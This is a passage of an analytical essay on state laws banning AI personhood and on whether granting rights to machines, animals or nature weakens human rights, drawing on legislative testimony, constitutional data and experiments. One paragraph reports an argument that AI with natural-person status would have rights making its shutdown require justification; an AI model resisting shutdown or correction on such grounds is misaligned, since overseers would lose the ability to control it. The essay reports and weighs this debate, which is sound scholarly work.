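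Newer bills concentrate on AI. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and four laws, most recently Tennessee's. The Tennessee law, enacted in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025), but not animals or nature. Oklahoma's House passed an AI bill 94 to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but it stalled in the Senate. Ohio's *House Bill 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Missouri's *HB 2286*, however, keeps nearly the same long list of exclusions as Utah's.

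Alexander and Caviola expect little immediate effect, because AI systems have no rights under existing law. The main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

### What the lawmakers feared

The devaluation of human rights was one of the reasons. Nichols told an Idaho Senate committee that organisations were using personhood to give non-humans rights equal to those of people, and that this was "devaluing our rights". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) include letters in which several residents used the same sentence to warn that human rights for computers, animals and nature would "degrade human dignity and our unalienable rights". The identical wording suggests that a campaign supplied it.

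These are much clearer uses of the inflation argument than anything in the European open letter, but the evidence for them is thin. When a colleague asked whether nonhuman personhood was causing problems in Idaho, Nichols said there had been no such efforts there and called the bill "proactive". She gave examples from elsewhere: a tree that owns itself, an orangutan brought to Florida with its personhood intact, and a planned robot brothel in Texas whose robots would have had workers' rights. Liebman concludes that all three examples misrepresented the law. Even if they had been accurate, none of them involved a person whose own rights had been weakened.

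The Idaho and Utah laws also left the legal status of companies unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the devaluation argument, since companies are non-human persons. Idaho senator Michelle Stennett called this inconsistent, and Nichols replied only that the bill wouldn't affect companies. Richard Jensen, an electrical engineer who testified in North Dakota, was more consistent and wanted companies to lose their personhood too.

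Supporters of the objection could answer that nobody regards a company as an equal, whereas rights for an ape or a robot would express equality with humans. Nichols probably meant this, since she complained that people's rights were becoming "coequal" with those of animals and AI. But then the fear is about human rank, and a ban on torture could still protect people just as well after an elephant gained a right to liberty.

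Lawmakers and witnesses also gave reasons other than devaluation. Nichols said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared for its business. A North Dakota family organisation predicted that such cases would tie up the courts, which is a crowding-out argument. Cody Maynard, the sponsor in Oklahoma, wanted to keep people from using AI to avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). State Senator Mark Pody gave a religious reason, distinguishing man-made systems from "God-created life", in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

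### How far machines resemble animals

Gellers uses animal rights and the rights of nature to assess the case for robots, and the comparison works in some respects. A test based on agency or sentience can be applied to a machine as well as to an ape. Legal personhood also doesn't require a mind. New Zealand recognises the Whanganui River, which has spiritual significance for Māori, as a legal person without requiring proof that it can suffer.

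The comparison is weaker when the case for rights rests on suffering. Many animals can suffer, so refusing them rights may leave a real victim without protection. Whether machines can suffer is disputed. Liebman cites researchers who argue that AI consciousness is possible and others who deny that current systems have any subjective experience. A mistake in either direction could be serious, but people can argue for protecting pigs without first settling whether machines are conscious.

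Machines can also be copied. Jensen told the North Dakota committee that duplicating an AI was as simple as copying and pasting a file. Alexander and Caviola warn that if AI systems could vote, one company could create enormous numbers of digital voters. In a town with 100,000 human voters, a firm that registered 900,000 copies would reduce humans to a tenth of the electorate. Farms also breed animals in huge numbers, but giving hens a right not to be caged would not dilute anyone's vote.

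The comparison with printing money fits voting best, because each human vote would have less influence even if every copy were a genuine rights-holder. But this loss comes from how elections work, and it wouldn't extend to rights that don't depend on a share of a total. A million copies with a right not to be deleted would not weaken a human's right to a fair trial, although they might compete with that person for court time.

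Owners' incentives also differ. Farms and zoos would generally lose if their animals became persons. An AI company might gain if personhood let it shift liability to its systems or control their votes and property, but it could also lose if they gained a right to refuse work. A company's support for or opposition to its machines' rights is therefore poor evidence of whether the machines need them.

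Alexander and Caviola propose narrower laws to address these dangers, such as banning AIs from voting or from accessing bank accounts or the stock market. A voting ban would stop a company from multiplying its votes but leave open whether a machine that could suffer should have any protection.

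## Do new rights-holders weaken the rights of people?

Tammy Nichols told Idaho's senators that new rights-holders devalue people's rights. Her claim is largely empirical, and researchers have tested parts of it with surveys, laboratory experiments and data on constitutions. Some defenders of new rights think the objection fails regardless of the data.

### Three replies to the objection

The critic who quoted Wellman's admission about public speakers replies that the inflation objection is empty. It includes no way to identify false rights, so anyone can use it against any right they dislike. Philosophers disagree about the test for a genuine right, and leaving the choice to an official body only moves the dispute to which body should decide. In practice, the critic argues, people are suspicious of whatever established institutions have not yet accepted, especially welfare rights and demands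 for far-reaching social change. A machine's right would be new almost by definition, so it would always start at a disadvantage.

Much of this is right, and Griffin conceded part of it when he gave up the complaint about numbers. But a warning can be true without settling particular cases. The warning that overusing antibiotics makes them less effective for everyone doesn't tell a doctor which patients need them, but it is a good reason to prescribe carefully, because there is plenty of evidence that bacteria become resistant. The inflation objection needs similar evidence that recognizing new rights-holders weakens the rights of people.

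In OpenGlobalRights' *The flawed case against more-than-human rights*, Gellers responds to the related claim that rights are a pie of fixed size. He points out that excluded groups have repeatedly won rights, and that opponents used the pie argument against groups whom everyone now agrees to protect. He grants that new rights-holders may bring new conflicts, but thinks legislatures and courts can settle them.

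The best answer to Gellers is that it is easier to add rights than to add the things people need to enjoy them. Men kept their votes when women gained theirs, but each man's share of the electorate fell by about half. That loss was just, because men had never deserved the extra influence. Whether people would also be giving up an unfair advantage to machines depends on whether machines have a good claim to rights.

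In The MIT Press Reader, Gunkel warns against assuming that robot rights must be human rights. He follows the jurist Wesley Hohfeld in dividing rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. A privilege leaves its holder free to do something, as when Virginia lets delivery robots use the pavement, while a claim puts a duty on someone else.

Gunkel's point works well for small, practical rights. But devaluation depends on how people react, and they may not distinguish between Hohfeld's categories. If newspapers reported a robot's right of way as "human rights for robots", readers might react to that phrase rather than to the limited right it described. The point is also less reassuring about a machine that qualified for rights because of what it was, as humans do, since its basic rights might closely resemble ours.

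### What a loss of force would look like

Suppose a country gives some robots a right not to be destroyed without good reason, and over the next ten years its police mistreat more prisoners. The increase could be due to devaluation, if officials had come to take all rights less seriously. It could also be due to crowding out, if the government had moved prison inspectors to robot cases. If courts had allowed rougher treatment of prisoners to protect robots, it would be due to a conflict of rights.

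To show devaluation, a researcher would need to find a decline in those of people's rights that are unrelated to robots and don't compete with robot rights for money or staff. The decline would also have to be larger than in similar countries that had given robots no rights. A survey could help by asking whether people are less persuaded than before by the complaint "this violates her rights".

### Constitutions with long lists of rights

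The most extensive test is in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, by the American law professors Chilton and Versteeg (2025). They suggest that a long list of rights gives a government excuses to fulfil only the ones it likes, because it can't afford to fulfil them all and the rights conflict with each other. People may also start to see the whole list as a set of wishes, so a ban on torture listed beside a "right to enjoy the city" might look like one more aspiration. This last point is very close to Cranston's argument.

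Chilton and Versteeg counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained, in up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018. They compared these counts with a score for how well governments respect human rights in practice. Countries with more constitutional rights tended to have worse scores, even after adjusting for wealth, population and level of democracy. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile for number of rights was associated with a fall in the score from 0.39 to −0.14, a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation.

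They then followed 96 new constitutions from five years before adoption to ten years after. Scores were about 0.3 lower after the adoption of the 23 constitutions with at least 55 rights than after the other 73. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which counts against the idea that countries already in decline write longer lists of rights.

This is evidence for the inflation argument, and better than anything its classic authors offered. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights "inflation"* calls the claim that too many rights trivialise the concept "unproved". It is still unproved, but it now has some support. Chilton and Versteeg accept that they cannot establish cause, because countries did not get their constitutions at random. A new ruler who never intends to keep promises might make many of them, and so cause both the long list of rights and the decline.

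The historical trend also differs from the comparison between countries, because lists of rights and respect for rights grew together. The median constitution grew from 24 rights in 1946 to 44 in 2018, while the median human rights score rose from about 0 to 0.95. Other improvements may have hidden some harm from the longer lists, but any such harm was not large enough to stop respect for rights from growing.

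The study's main limitation when applied to robots is that it counts rights, not rights-holders. The category closest to adding holders is probably equality rights, which extend equal protection to different groups. Of the five categories, these had the weakest negative relationship with the human rights score. This is only weak evidence, because countries with many rights of one type usually have many of the others too.

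### How Russia used one right against another

Chilton and Versteeg's case study of Russia helps show how the damage might happen. Russia's 1993 constitution had an unusually long list of rights. Its average human rights score fell from about −1.2 in the five years before adoption to −1.8 in the ten years after.

In 2012 members of the punk group Pussy Riot performed a protest against Vladimir Putin in a Moscow cathedral. A court sent the main performers to penal colonies for two years, reasoning that they had violated the Orthodox community's right to worship. Lawmakers later defended decriminalising some domestic violence as protection for the family, which the constitution also guarantees.

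These are conflicts of rights, or at least are presented as such. The Russian state appealed to religious freedom because the appeal still carried some weight, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rights had lost their force. Freedom of religion is also one of the oldest civil rights, so a constitution with far fewer rights would still have included it and provided the same excuse.

A government could misuse a machine's rights in the same way. If the law protected the dignity of an official chatbot, a prosecutor might charge a satirist with violating it. This risk would be a good reason to be careful about giving machines a right to dignity, but not about giving them a right to own an insurance policy.

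### What people expect, and how they behave

If long lists of rights make the public value rights less, some people should notice. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed 4,046 Chileans in August 2022, shortly before a referendum on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. Among respondents who had to say whether more constitutional rights were better, 76.8% said yes.

In an experiment within the survey, respondents imagined a country that already had a right to healthcare or to gender equality and was about to add 5, 10, 15 or 20 new rights. They predicted the effect on the existing right, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The average prediction was 3.14 for healthcare and 3.60 for gender equality, and the number of new rights made little difference. These Chileans did not expect rights inflation, although they may have been wrong about what governments would do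 or how their own attitudes would change.

*Aspirational Rules* (Leibovitch, Stremitzer and Versteeg, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment on how people respond to very demanding rules. Participants earned a fixed wage for a task with several parts and were given unenforced rules about how much effort each part required. When one rule demanded extreme effort, participants did less on that part than under a reasonable rule, and they may also have followed the other rules less well. This supports Cranston's worry about promises that nobody can keep, but the experiment varied how demanding the rules were, not how many there were.

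*Enumerating rights* (2023) found another kind of side effect. Participants cooperated less when an action was described positively, as something they had a right to do. This "entitlement effect", as the paper calls it, suggests that rights can make people less generous to each other. But the participants seem to have taken their rights more seriously, which is the opposite of devaluation.

None of these studies measured what happens to people's rights when machines gain rights. Anyone who applies the findings to robots has to assume that adding a new rights-holder affects people's rights in the same way as promising a new right.

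### Court time and scholarly attention

Crowding out is easier to demonstrate. Suppose a court can hear 1,000 claims a year and receives that many, all from people. If machines then gain the right to sue and file another 200 a year, one claim in six goes unheard. If the court chooses claims at random, about 167 of the unheard claims are from people and 33 are from machines. If unheard claims carry over and the court's capacity and the number of new claims stay the same, the backlog reaches 1,000 claims, a full year's work, after five years.

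The people who wait are worse off, but their rights mean what they meant before. Hiring a fifth more judges would clear each year's claims on time, but would do little if the problem were that judges had stopped caring about rights. Another 200 claims from companies or tenants would cause the same delay. A legislature could also put people's claims first, or charge the machines' owners enough to pay for the extra judges.

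Birhane and van Dijk apply similar reasoning to attention, arguing that debate about robot rights diverts it from urgent problems such as biased software, exploited workers and lost privacy, which mainly hurt the least privileged. Gellers, following Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga, replies that democratic politics should decide which problems come first. That is a fair answer to who should choose, but it doesn't rule out that the debate is a distraction.

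In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Rahulrajan Karthikeyan and Moses Boudourides looked for signs of an imbalance in publication records. They counted 9,694 publications on robot rights and machine moral status, and 8,769 on reducing algorithmic bias. But the work on bias had 3,808 separate grants, compared with 1,384, and links to 902 policy documents, compared with 136. Per publication, the work on bias had about three times as many grants and seven times as many links to policy documents.

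The figures suggest a mismatch between what scholars discuss and what institutions act on, but they don't show one field displacing the other. They fit poorly with the argument that robot rights distract from present harms, since funders and policymakers already favour work on those harms. Supporting that argument would require evidence that research on bias lost money or influence as research on robot rights grew.

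### The example of companies

Birhane and van Dijk later made a stronger argument from history with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), they argue that robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, not human rights. In their view, the most important effect of corporate rights has been to undermine the rights of workers, consumers and voters by giving capital more power over politics and law. They call robot rights a smoke screen that could protect today's AI industry from legal accountability.

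This may be the best evidence that new non-human rights-holders can leave people worse off, but the harm occurs because the rights involved still have force. If a company uses its right to free speech to defeat a limit on political spending, it wins because judges take free speech seriously. Voters lose influence to a stronger rival, though their own right to speak is no weaker as a right.

Defenders of robot rights can reply that the comparison with companies depends on which rights a machine would have. Company rights usually benefit the people who own or run the company. A machine's right to refuse dangerous work would limit its owner's power, at least if the owner didn't control what the machine asked for. A right to make political donations would be much easier to abuse.

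Recent opponents also tend to worry about power and accountability. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) objects that the rich have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape responsibility, and that investors now want to extend personhood to robots. *From Slaves to Synths?*, which also raises the trivialisation worry, argues that company law already struggles with abuse of limited liability and that a similar shield for AI would make the problem worse.

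Another concern is control over machines. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) explains that a state can dissolve a company at its discretion, so a machine with company-style status would already have a legal off-switch. A machine that counted as a natural person would have basic rights that no state could revoke, and switching it off would need a justification. The paper argues that due process and a balancing of rights can make AI rights compatible with safety. Someone who doubts this has a serious reason to oppose natural personhood for AI, but that reason concerns the danger of the machines and would apply even if the new rights left the value of everyone else's rights unchanged.

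### Concern for animals and concern for people

New rights-holders might also harm people indirectly if sympathy were limited, so that someone who cared about robots had less concern left for refugees. Research on attitudes toward animals gives some evidence. *Animals Are People Too* (Park and Valentino 2019) used data from 1993–94 and 2008 from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. About 30% of respondents agreed that animals should have the same moral rights as human beings.

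Park and Valentino found that people who supported animal rights were also more likely to accept homosexuality, favour citizenship for the American-born children of undocumented immigrants, and support government help for the poor, for Black Americans and for the sick. These links remained after they controlled for political ideology, religion, income and education. Supporters of animal rights were also more likely to support a woman president, but this link was too weak to rule out chance. States with stronger protections for gay people, undocumented immigrants and victims of hate crimes also tended to have stronger animal protection laws.

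This is the opposite of what a simple theory of limited sympathy predicts, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off within each person. Richer households spend more on both food and holidays, yet any household that spends an extra €100 on a holiday has €100 less for food. Similarly, some people may have more concern for everyone and still have to divide a limited amount of it.

The survey also can't show what would happen if a law changed. A person who already supports animal rights may welcome a ruling in favour of an elephant, while someone else may resent it and become less sympathetic to rights in general. An experiment could test for these effects by telling randomly chosen participants that a court had given a machine a right, and then asking all participants how strongly they supported fair trials or help for refugees. Many people already love a dog, but few have any reason to trust an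 AI company, so they might react differently to rights for machines than to rights for animals.

### A machine that passed Griffin's test

Griffin's test is normative agency, and a machine that only carried out its user's plans would fail it, however cleverly it did so. To pass, a machine would need its own aims and the ability to reflect on them and revise them. Fluent talk about its goals would be weak evidence of such agency, since a developer could train a machine to talk that way.

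If a machine did pass Griffin's test, he could still reserve the term "human rights" for humans, but he would need another name for equally serious rights with the same basis. Birhane and van Dijk would reject the machine's claim whatever its abilities. They hold that a robot lacks the lived, bodily experience of a human being and isn't the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. If they are right, we can reject robot rights without appealing to rights inflation.

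A machine's rights would probably differ in content from ours because of what Griffin calls "practicalities". Switching off a machine that its owner can restart tomorrow is not much like killing a person. A right to minimum provision might mean electricity and computing time instead of food and shelter.

### When rights-holders can be copied

If machines had a right to welfare, copying them could reduce what each person receives. Suppose a city has a welfare fund of €10 million for 10,000 residents in need, or €1,000 each. If a firm creates 90,000 copies of a machine that qualifies for help, and the fund stays the same size, everyone's share falls to €100. If the copies could vote, they would dilute residents' votes in the same way. Copying would also worsen the earlier problem of overloaded courts, since a single machine could become 1,000 claimants overnight. A court with room for 1,000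 claims could then have 2,000.

The people who lose €900 would have good reason to complain, even if the loss is called crowding out. A law could require whoever makes a copy to support it, much as parents have to support their children. It could also count identical copies as one claimant until they develop differently. Alexander and colleagues limit their case for personhood to AI systems that are "suitably individuated", which roughly means that we can tell where one ends and another begins.

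These rules would be easy to justify for machines that were persons only in law. They would be harder to defend if each copy could suffer or had its own life to lead. Counting a thousand such beings as one would protect the city's budget by denying 999 of them a share, so it would probably be fairer to limit copying in advance.
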